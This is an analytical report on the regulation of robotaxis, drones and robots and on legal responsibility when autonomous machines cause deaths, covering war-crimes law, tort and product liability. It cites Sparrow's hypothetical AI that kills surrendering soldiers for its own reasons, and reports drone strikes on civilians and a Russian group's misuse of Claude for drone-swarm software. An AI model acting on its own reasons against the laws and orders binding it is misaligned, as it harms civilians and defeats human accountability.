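California requires permits that federal law does not. Under rules its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026, a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before applying to run a commercial service. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives the minimum distance for each test stage as 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. Companies must also submit a safety case. The mileage alone proves little about safety. By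 the 3/n rule, 50,000 miles without an injury crash shows only that the injury crash rate is below 60 per million miles, which is about 16 times the human rate in Waymo's comparison.

An analysis for the California Assembly Transportation Committee counted 36 companies with permits to test with a driver and six with permits to test without one. To charge fares, a company also needs approval from the state's utilities commission. Waymo submitted one filing in January, supplemented it in May and received approval on 14 August (CPUC, 2026).

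Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains that an officer at a traffic stop leaves the notice with the car's registration papers. The company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the driving endangered someone. A company that doesn't forward the notice can lose its permit. According to the Miami Herald, the DMV reviews each incident and decides what the company must correct. The DMV's memo sets no fine for the violation itself.

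Small fines might not achieve much. San Francisco gave Waymo 589 parking tickets in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 by 19 July 2026 (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*). Fines since January 2025 came to $957,008, or about $115 per ticket. The fleet grew over the same period, so tickets per car may not have risen. Still, the fines haven't stopped the parking violations, and losing a permit would cost the company far more.

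The April rules also let local emergency officials mark an area on a map and order driverless cars out of it. The company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes, and no more may enter until the incident is over. Such an order could work well during a wildfire or a long police operation, but it helps less in the first minutes of a house fire, before anyone has marked the area. A car that has frozen may be unable to leave, and in a blackout the order may not reach the car.

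It is too early to say how well these measures work. The California DMV seems to have published no count of police notices or emergency orders, and there is no public record of how quickly cars have left a marked area. Better data may follow, because the DMV now requires reports of miles driven and of cars that get stuck during driverless operation, which together would show how often cars get stuck per mile.

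The DMV can also restrict part of a company's operations instead of suspending all of them. When it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November, the order covered both commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo's city service continued, and Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company could still test on freeways with a specialist at the wheel. In 2023, by contrast, the DMV stopped all of Cruise's driverless operations. A narrower order disrupts the company and its passengers less, so officials can use it earlier.

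### Drones beyond the operator's sight

Since 2016, American rules have required the pilot of a small commercial drone to keep it in sight unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. Police in Chula Vista needed a waiver to send drones across their city. A company that wanted one person to oversee many delivery drones had to negotiate exceptions to rules that assumed one pilot per aircraft. In August 2025, two months after a presidential order to make flights beyond the pilot's sight easier, the FAA proposed replacing individual waivers with standing permits for smaller operations and certificates for larger ones. Staff would supervise largely automated flights without needing a pilot's licence.

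The EU requires a remote pilot to take responsibility for every flight, even if the drone navigates by itself. Perlo and colleagues explain that EU rules distinguish automatic drones, which follow a preset route, from autonomous ones, which can change course without the pilot. Pilots of autonomous drones must pass theoretical and practical courses. But national authorities often accept a pilot's own declaration that a flight poses little danger to people nearby.

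Aviation rules mainly protect other aircraft and people on the ground. A search drone can comply with all of them and still miss survivors, because no one has to test its recognition software before a rescue crew relies on it.

### Robots and the AI Act in Europe

The EU regulates cars, drones and other robots under separate laws. A national authority has to approve a car's automated driving system before anyone can buy it. That is why Tesla's supervised system reached Dutch customers only in April 2026, years after Americans began using it. Most ground robots that aren't vehicles will come under the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive and generally applies from 20 January 2027.

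The Machinery Regulation covers hazards such as faulty emergency stops and people trapped inside a machine. It also forbids autonomous machines from acting outside their defined task and area of movement. Makers can assess most machines themselves, but they need an outside assessor if a safety function depends on certain kinds of machine learning. A robot whose learned software decides when to stop for a person could need one, while a robot that walks with a learned policy but stops using a conventional sensor might not. Makers therefore have a reason to keep the safety function separate and simple, which designers of runtime monitors also recommend.

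The AI Act, in force since 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" software, such as managing risks, keeping logs and allowing human oversight. The EU postponed many of these duties in 2026. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, including some in policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The Machinery Regulation will therefore apply to robots for more than 18 months before those product duties begin.

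Perlo and colleagues find the two laws confusing in combination. The Machinery Regulation requires makers to keep data on safety decisions for a year, they point out, while the AI Act requires logs for at least six months. This conflict is smaller than they suggest, because keeping the data for a year satisfies both. Their objection to the rule that people must be able to correct a machine "at all times" is stronger. The rule could mean that a person must be able to intervene immediately, or only that a software update can correct the machine later.

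The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them. Because the exemption depends on purpose, if a company sells one drone to an army and a version of it to a fire brigade, the Act can cover only the fire brigade's version. The Machinery Regulation also excludes weapons. The main legal check on an autonomous weapon before use is therefore the state's own weapons review.

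### Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns a driver's duties to companies. An "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer, is responsible for how the car drives, and a licensed operator oversees journeys that have nobody in charge on board. The cars must be as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, a standard Koopman prefers to that of the average driver. The government planned to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027, with pilot services from spring 2026. Perlo and colleagues think these roles could be a model for other robots, though care robots in people's homes have no comparable body of law to build on.

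In 2026 China issued a national standard system for humanoid robots and embodied AI. It sets priorities in six areas, including safety and ethics, for standards on parts, complete machines and their uses. Liu notes that it does not itself require regular reports on where robots work or how they affect jobs. Chinese officials have also announced rules on over-the-air software updates for driverless cars, because an update can hide a defect or introduce one, as happened with Waymo's school-bus fault.

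### Police robots

On 7 July 2016, a gunman killed five police officers in Dallas, Texas. After hours of failed negotiation, police fixed about a pound of plastic explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him by remote control and detonated the explosive. This was the first known case of American police killing someone with a robot. The police chief said the alternatives would have exposed officers to grave danger, and a grand jury later declined to charge those involved.

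In November 2022 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police kill with remotely controlled robots as a last resort, then reversed the decision a week later after protests. Oakland police had considered arming a robot with a shotgun but dropped the idea. Both debates arose because a 2021 California law requires police to seek local approval for their policies on military equipment. Six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics, pledged in 2022 not to arm their general-purpose robots, but the pledge doesn't bind their competitors.

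The Dallas robot had no autonomy. An officer steered it and officers chose when to detonate the charge, so they could have stopped if the gunman had surrendered. An autonomous robot would have to detect the surrender itself. Determining whether force was lawful would also be harder than it is for many weapons used in war, where an enemy soldier can be a lawful target even while asleep. American police may generally use deadly force only against someone who poses a serious threat, and that threat may end the moment the person drops a gun.

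Courts would also have less to examine, because nobody would have decided to use force at the moment of the killing. They normally ask whether a reasonable officer in that situation would have used force, but here they would probably have to judge the earlier decision to send the robot. Police couldn't claim self-defence for a robot, even a remotely controlled one, so they could justify killing with one only if other people were in danger.

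The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover city police, and the Geneva talks concern armed conflict. In the United States, that leaves the general law on police force and whatever policy a city has adopted.

### Where the rules fall short

Perlo and colleagues compared American, British and EU rules with the risks of embodied AI. They found that cars are easier to regulate than general-purpose robots because cars stay on roads. A general-purpose robot may enter homes, shops and schools, and it is often unclear which agency should certify it. Laboratories that test materials and locks are not equipped to judge learned behaviour. They also found few reliable tests of what such robots can safely do, and only vague requirements for monitoring them after sale.

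They recommend that robots pass a safety evaluation before public use and come with a document stating how the maker trained them and where they are meant to work. The law could then confine each robot to those places. They also name AV STEP as a promising model for other machines, so its withdrawal leaves the United States further from what they propose.

The usefulness of certification would depend heavily on the quality of the tests. A robot could pass standard trials and still fail once someone moved its camera. Until better tests exist, incident reports may do more good than certification, because they record failures that nobody thought to test for.

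Liu argues that the central problem is delay, which he calls governance lag. He divides it into the time officials need to see what robots are doing, the time they then take to respond, and the time before help reaches people who lose out. He counts a response only if it changes an enforceable duty, starts a formal review or delivers support. He is mainly concerned with jobs. Official statistics record whether a warehouse worker is employed but not which of their tasks a robot has taken over.

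The same measure can be applied to emergency scenes. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had recorded dozens of cases of driverless cars interfering with its work. California's law on emergency orders passed in September 2024 and took effect in July 2026, almost three years after that count. NHTSA's July 2026 letter would not count as a response by this measure because it created no new duty.

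Liu does not measure any lags, and he acknowledges that there is little data on general-purpose robots. A quick response can also be a bad one. If California had banned all driverless cars in 2023, it would have responded quickly but stopped Waymo from building what is now the best safety record of any of these machines.

### Do strict rules cost lives?

Developers argue that delaying driverless cars also leads to deaths, because human drivers cause tens of thousands a year in the United States. In *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report, Kalra and Groves modelled the effect of allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they were far safer. Earlier deployment saved more lives in most scenarios, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades. They assumed that the public would keep using the cars after early crashes, but Cruise's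 experience puts that assumption in doubt.

According to Waymo's figures, its cars have about 0.2 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths per million miles than human drivers. If a rule delayed deployment and prevented 100 million miles of Waymo's driving, there would be about 20 more such crashes, provided those miles would have replaced ordinary driving on similar streets.

The industry mainly objects to limits on the number of vehicles and to rules that differ between states. Inside Global Tech (2026) notes that manufacturers have long regarded the federal exemption process as a roadblock. In July 2026, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress to lift deployment caps and create a voluntary pilot programme that would override state laws, though he also wanted mandatory safety management and data sharing. In Washington, DC, which does not allow cars to operate without a driver,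 companies supported a bill to create permits but objected to its fleet limits and mileage tax. Eno reports that some disabled residents supported driverless cars because ride-hailing drivers refuse passengers with guide dogs.

The argument is strong against a fixed cap on a company with a good record. It is much weaker for a newcomer, because Waymo's record isn't evidence that another company's software is safe, and staged permits can test that. It is also weak against California's emergency rules, since requiring a company to answer a fire chief within 30 seconds doesn't keep a safe car off the road. The freeway ban is harder to judge because Waymo's published comparison excludes freeways.

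## Who answers when an autonomous machine kills or injures someone?

A court can usually punish a person for a death only if that person did something blameworthy, but it can often make a company or a government pay even if nobody there did. When an autonomous machine causes the harm, punishment is harder to justify than payment, because the people involved may not have chosen the harm or been able to foresee it. A machine that learns can act in ways its makers and users cannot predict, so it seems unfair to blame them. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) reviews the debate since then and contrasts "fatalists", who think nothing can close the gap, with "deflationists", who think existing institutions can cope with it.

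### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to weapons. He imagines a sophisticated AI that controls an aircraft and bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI knows they are surrendering but has its own reasons for killing them, such as the burden of guarding prisoners. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks whom to try when an AI does it.

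His main premise is that an army may fight only in ways that leave someone answerable for the deaths it causes. Otherwise it treats its enemies "like vermin". He accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault, but objects to any weapon that typically leaves nobody to blame.

The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong target, the army has accepted that risk. A machine that learns from experience will make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor controlled. Sparrow thinks blaming the programmers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.

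Armies would normally blame the officer who ordered the attack, as they do when a shell lands off target. Sparrow thinks this is fair as long as the weapon is merely unpredictable. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence what it does but don't determine it. A court would then be punishing the officer for a decision the officer did not make.

Sparrow argues that the machine itself cannot be held responsible, because punishment has to make the offender suffer, and a machine that cannot suffer cannot be punished, even by destroying it. If a machine could suffer as people do, it would count as a person, and sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put a person at risk.

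Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but not mature enough to bear the blame. An army could still blame the officer, but that would be unfair, and blaming nobody would be unfair to the dead. He concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

Sparrow's argument depends on a very demanding idea of autonomy, in which robots have something like beliefs, desires and values, and can revise them. He says that existing weapons are still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. A drone that searches its camera images for propane tanks is much closer to a shell than to a disobedient pilot, because it has no reasons of its own. His argument therefore doesn't show that nobody can be blamed for the weapons now in use.

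### Replies to Sparrow

Schmitt (2013) concentrates on the decision to launch. Schmitt considers an operator guilty of an indiscriminate attack if they send a weapon that can't distinguish civilians from fighters into an area where the two are mixed. In Schmitt's view, a commander who ordered the launch, or knew about it and did nothing, is also guilty, and so is a programmer who sets a weapon to commit war crimes.

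Schmitt's argument is a good answer for commanders who know that a weapon is unsuitable, but not for one who had good reason to trust it. Suppose a drone made one wrong attack in 1,000 during realistic tests, its commander checked the area before launch, and it still hit a family's car. The argument gives no reason to blame her.

Simpson and Müller (2016) accept in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that some deaths are nobody's fault. But they reject an argument based on a comparison with child soldiers. Joseph Kony, leader of the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, is responsible for killings by the children he armed, because it is at least negligent to give a weapon to someone who isn't competent to use it. Anyone who deploys an incompetent robot is responsible for its killings for the same reason.

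Simpson and Müller then compare weapons to bridges. Engineers build a bridge to a required level of reliability, called its tolerance level. If the bridge collapses because someone drove a 7-ton truck over it despite a 5-ton limit, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the builders put too much sand in the concrete, the builders are responsible. But if the bridge met a reasonable standard and a flood expected once in 300 years destroys it, nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller think a weapon can be acceptable on the same terms if it distributes risk fairly, and that governments have a duty to set the standard.

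The principle is convincing, but it requires someone to set a tolerance level and measure whether the weapon meets it. Simpson and Müller point out that one patient's hallucinations don't show whether a drug exceeds a permitted rate of one in 1,000, because measuring the rate takes data on many patients. No government seems to have published a permitted error rate for autonomous weapons, and their actual error rate is unknown. A commander could therefore describe almost any mistake as an unavoidable accident.

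Others would divide responsibility or assign it in advance. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command already provides a way to share it. Some philosophers suggest that a senior official could agree beforehand to answer for whatever a weapon does. Such an agreement could oblige the official to explain, resign or pay, but it would not make them criminally guilty, because courts punish people for what they themselves did and knew.

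According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the parties to the weapons convention in Geneva have affirmed human responsibility and a responsible chain of human command. This rules out blaming the machine but leaves open which person to blame.

Human mistakes in war often go unpunished as well. After the American gunship attack on the hospital in Kunduz, the military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, because its investigators found that nobody had intended to hit a hospital. In *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) disputes that accountability gaps are inevitable, with or without AI. Their size depends partly on whether the law punishes people who knowingly take a serious risk.

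### When is a mistake a war crime?

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally requires both intent and knowledge. Under Article 30, a person intends a death if they mean to cause it or know that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. Recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk, is not enough. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) says the ICC confirmed this strict reading in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader.

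Recklessness matters because a pilot who attacks a bus can usually see it, while someone who launches an autonomous drone may know only that there is a risk of hitting one. Suppose a commander knows that a drone has a 10% chance of attacking a bus instead of an army truck. If she launches it and it hits a bus, she was reckless, but she didn't intend to attack civilians or know that she would. On the strict reading, she has not committed the war crime of attacking civilians.

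If she launches 50 such drones and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one attacks a bus is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. She can then be almost certain that civilians will be hit, though she can't know which drone will hit them. She would still escape blame if a court looked at each launch separately, so it matters a great deal whether judges consider one attack or the whole operation.

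Additional Protocol I requires that its most serious crimes be committed "wilfully", which the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpreted to include recklessness. This makes a reckless launch that kills people easier to prosecute under the protocol's standard than under the Rome Statute. But *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Opinio Juris, 2022) explains that the protocol also requires death or serious injury, whereas the Rome Statute can punish the attack itself. A deliberate attack that misses is therefore easier to prosecute under the Rome Statute.

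The Asser Institute's *New publication*, a summary of an earlier article by Bo, says that even if the Rome Statute included recklessness, most cases would still fall short of that standard, because working with autonomous systems changes what people are aware of. An operator who trusts the software too much may not realise there is a serious risk, so automation bias could become a defence. A commander who never asked for the test results could make the same argument. To prevent this, the law would also have to impose a duty to find out how often the weapon fails.

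The law on failing to stop an attack is uncertain too. Another summary from the Asser Institute describes a weapon programmed to attack tanks that targets a bus full of civilians. A supervisor who sees this and does nothing seems blameworthy but may not be criminally liable. According to Opinio Juris, criminal liability for doing nothing ostensibly applies only to crimes defined by their result, which may exclude the Rome Statute's crimes of unlawful attack. If the weapon has no radio link, nobody can stop it anyway.

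### Commanders and states

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes military commanders liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is easier to prove than intent, but it may not settle who is responsible when an autonomous machine kills or injures someone.

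*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), a paper about cyber weapons, explains why a commander may not be liable for what an autonomous machine does. In the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander, appeal judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal rejected negligence as a basis for liability. They required information that had actually put the commander on notice, and held that awareness of just any risk was not enough. The ICC's standard is deliberately broader, but a machine that acts within seconds may give its commander no warning.

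Command responsibility also requires someone else to have committed a crime. Rethinking SLIC, a legal research project, points out that a drone can't form an intent, so there may be no crime for the commander to answer for. The rule can still apply if a subordinate committed a crime by launching the drone.

State responsibility avoids these problems. Under Article 4 of the UN International Law Commission's rules, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, including its armed forces. Malik and colleagues stress that it makes no difference who or what carried out the act. Usually, no one has to prove a guilty mind. The state owes full reparation for an unlawful act, but it generally owes nothing if the act was lawful. If an army takes every feasible precaution and its drone still hits a family's car, the attack may have been lawful.

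In a 2016 article titled "War Torts", the American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed that states pay for serious violations caused by their autonomous weapons, even if no individual was criminally to blame. A tort is a civil wrong, for which a court orders payment instead of punishment. In a 2022 article, she proposed that states also pay for civilian harm from lawful attacks, whatever the weapon.

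War torts would suit victims better than a criminal trial, since they wouldn't have to prove what anyone was thinking. Armies would also have a financial reason to choose safer weapons, although a rich state could simply pay and keep using the same ones. The larger problem is getting states to accept the system, because those most likely to owe money have the least reason to join.

### Who could answer for the Zaporizhzhia strike?

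Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the three deaths at the petrol station in July 2026, since the drone's operators "selected a target category, not a victim". A prosecutor may not need to answer that question, because the Rome Statute also makes it a crime to deliberately attack civilian objects. That crime is complete even if nobody dies, so it would be no defence that the drone hit a wall before it reached the propane tanks.

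To convict the operators, prosecutors would have to identify them and prove they knew the station was civilian. The operators might say they believed it supplied Ukrainian troops. The code that Ukrainian officials describe could be strong evidence of what the operators meant to attack, because it was on the drone before launch. Prosecutors would need to produce that code and show that nobody had altered it. To convict anyone over the deaths as well, they might argue that whoever blows up gas tanks at a working petrol station knows people will be nearby.

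Prosecutors often infer intent from how a drone flew. They opened a war-crimes investigation after a Molniya drone killed a 61-year-old driver in the Kharkiv region on 14 July, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian drone tracked moving car on Kharkiv road*. The precise hit on a moving car suggested that a pilot was steering. When software steers, a precise hit is weaker evidence of intent, so the mission data matter more.

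Such investigations are routine. ZMINA's *Ukraine investigates over 16,000 Russian drone strikes on civilians* (2026) reports that Ukraine has opened more than 16,000 cases over attacks by short-range drones, which have killed 967 people. The Prosecutor General's Office of Ukraine opened another case after drones hit a supermarket in Zaporizhzhia, while officials were still checking whether anyone was hurt. No one appears to have publicly named a suspect in the petrol station strike.

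Commanders could be guilty of ordering the attack or, under Article 28, of failing to prevent it. Ukrainian officials told Kramer that Russia has been testing autonomous drones on civilian objects in the city since May. If so, someone senior probably approved the trials, and the repeated strikes should have put commanders on notice, even by the standard in the Blaškić case. The public evidence doesn't show which commanders were involved.

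Ukraine has pursued senior officers for other attacks. Its security service, the SSU, named Russia's top general, Valery Gerasimov, as a war-crimes suspect over a bombardment of Kyiv with 570 drones and missiles on 2 July 2026. The ICC had already issued a warrant for him in 2024 over strikes on Ukraine's power grid, but neither Ukraine nor the court has him in custody.

The developers would be easier to prosecute if they had trained the drone specifically to attack petrol stations than if they had supplied a general object detector. Under the Rome Statute, a person who helps with a crime is liable for that help only if they acted for the purpose of making the crime easier. The propane-tank category in the code is relevant evidence, but army fuel depots have propane tanks as well as petrol stations. Nobody has publicly identified the programmers.

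Records from software companies might help find developers in cases like this. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) describes a Russian group that used Claude to write software for an autonomous drone swarm. No public evidence links the group to the Zaporizhzhia drone. Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it shares intelligence from such cases with authorities where appropriate.

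Nvidia, which made the drone's computer module, is very unlikely to be criminally liable, because a prosecutor would have to show that it meant to help the attackers, and nothing published suggests this. A civil claim could rest on carelessness. In December 2025, Ukrainian civilians sued Intel, AMD and Texas Instruments in Texas, accusing them of ignoring signs that their chips were reaching Russian weapons. A similar claim against Nvidia would need evidence that it ignored warnings about particular resellers. Nvidia says it doesn't sell the modules in Russia and can't track each one after resale, according to The Insider. Ukrainian authorities say about 60% of the foreign parts in Russian weapons arrive through China. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants a treaty to make companies liable, and notes that the Geneva experts' text assigns them no responsibility.

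The case against Russia is the strongest. Ukraine would have to prove only that Russian forces launched the drone and that the attack was unlawful, for instance because the station was civilian. If a private group had launched it, Ukraine would need to show that Russia effectively controlled that operation, not just that it supplied the drone. Finding a court would be difficult, because Russia has not accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and the European Court of Human Rights can't hear complaints about anything Russia did after 16 September 2022.

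Ukraine would face similar questions if one of its autonomous drones killed civilians. When it joined the ICC in 2025, it declared that for seven years it would not accept the court's jurisdiction over war crimes by its citizens.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how a human operator can take the blame when a complex system fails, even though that person had only limited control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the operator protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

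In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber over the 2018 crash of its self-driving car in Arizona. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Federal investigators concluded that the driver could probably have avoided the crash if she had been watching the road. But they also criticised Uber's safety culture and its poor supervision of its drivers. The company had reduced the crew from two people to one some months before the crash, and its engineers had designed the software that kept changing its classification of Elaine Herzberg. Uber quickly reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family. Only the driver has a criminal record.

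Owners can also be prosecuted when a machine they are using kills someone. In December 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's older driver-assistance system, ran a red light near Los Angeles and killed two people in another car. The driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and received probation. Prosecutors did not charge Tesla.

When a robotaxi has no driver to blame, the blame may fall on remote staff. The remote assistant who told a Waymo car that a school bus's signals weren't active made a serious mistake, but Waymo had designed the car to drive on after that answer. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act offers some protection to the person in the driver's seat. While an approved system is driving, that person is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives. In war, the person at risk of being blamed is the operator who has seconds to approve each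 target.

### The Florida verdict against Tesla

Civil courts can divide responsibility in a way that criminal courts usually can't. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

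In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the harm at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. The plaintiffs had argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and encouraged them to trust it too much. Tesla blamed McGee alone, saying he had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed.

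The jury blamed both the driver and Tesla, which is roughly what Elish's argument calls for. Other juries may not do the same. Tesla had won earlier trials over Autopilot crashes in California, and the Florida jury heard evidence about one driver, one road and one version of the software.

Tesla has settled other cases, including two lawsuits in September 2025 over 2019 crashes in California, one of which killed 15-year-old Jovani Maldonado. The terms are confidential. Settlements pay families sooner and spare them a trial, but the public doesn't learn what the evidence showed about the software.

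### Product liability in the European Union

*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that most countries already have sophisticated civil and criminal liability rules. Learned software still makes it hard to decide what counts as a defect and to prove that one existed. Perlo and colleagues ask, for example, who should pay if a highly autonomous surgical robot removes a healthy organ.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A court can consider how a product learns after its sale. The maker also remains liable for defects in later updates under its control. If an update made European robotaxis drive past school buses, the company couldn't avoid liability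 by showing that the cars were safe when they left the factory.

The directive also makes defects easier to prove. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. One defence makers keep in many countries is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, and makers of learned software may well rely on it.

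A separate proposal would have helped people sue those who use AI carelessly, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. A patient could therefore sue the surgical robot's maker under the directive, but would have to rely on national law to sue the hospital for using the robot badly.

### Protection for American military contractors

American companies have much more protection when they build weapons for the government. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine pilot who drowned because he couldn't open his helicopter's escape hatch. The Supreme Court ruled that a contractor isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that only the contractor knew about.

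This legal test is hard to apply to learned software. The Pentagon might specify that a drone must recognise army trucks in 95% of test images without knowing what features the network uses to do so. If the drone then attacks a bus, a court would have to decide whether the government approved the faulty design or only a test score. The duty to warn at least gives companies a reason to report bad test results.

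The US government is immune from claims over combat in wartime, and courts have extended that protection to contractors. Families of people killed on the Iranian airliner that the USS *Vincennes* shot down sued the United States and companies that built the ship's weapon system. A federal appeals court rejected both claims in 1992. American troops can't sue the government over injuries connected with their service either. A soldier hit by his own side's drone might therefore have nobody to sue, though he would still be eligible for military benefits.

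### What victims can obtain

The table compares civilian and military cases. They differ in many ways, including the number of victims and the courts involved, so the amounts are only a rough guide.

| Event | What victims or their families obtained |
|---|---|
| Key Largo crash, 2019 | A verdict of about $243 million against Tesla for one death and one serious injury, which Tesla appealed |
| Cruise crash in San Francisco, 2023 | A settlement with the injured woman, reportedly of $8–12 million |
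| Iranian airliner, 1988 | $61.8 million from the United States in 1996 for 248 Iranian victims, or $150,000 to $300,000 each |
| Kunduz hospital, 2015 | Voluntary American payments of about $6,000 per death and $3,000 per injury |
| Zaporizhzhia strike, 2026 | No publicly reported payment |

The families of the Iranian victims received money because Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice and the two governments settled. The United States did not admit legal liability. People injured in war usually depend on their government to negotiate for them or on the attacker's willingness to pay.

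The Zaporizhzhia families could win a judgment in Ukraine, because its Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that Russia can't claim immunity in Ukrainian courts over war damage, but collecting the money would be difficult. They can also file claims with the Register of Damage for Ukraine, which the Council of Europe set up in 2023. The register records claims but doesn't pay them. More than 30 countries signed a convention in December 2025 to create a commission that would decide how much Russia owes. The commission would still need a source of money, such as Russian assets frozen abroad.

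Access to evidence differs just as much. In the Key Largo case, Tesla said it couldn't find data the car had recorded around the crash. An expert for the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's computer, and the jury heard about it. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake. A Ukrainian family has no comparable way to make the Russian army hand over its mission files, so its case depends on what investigators can recover from the wreckage.
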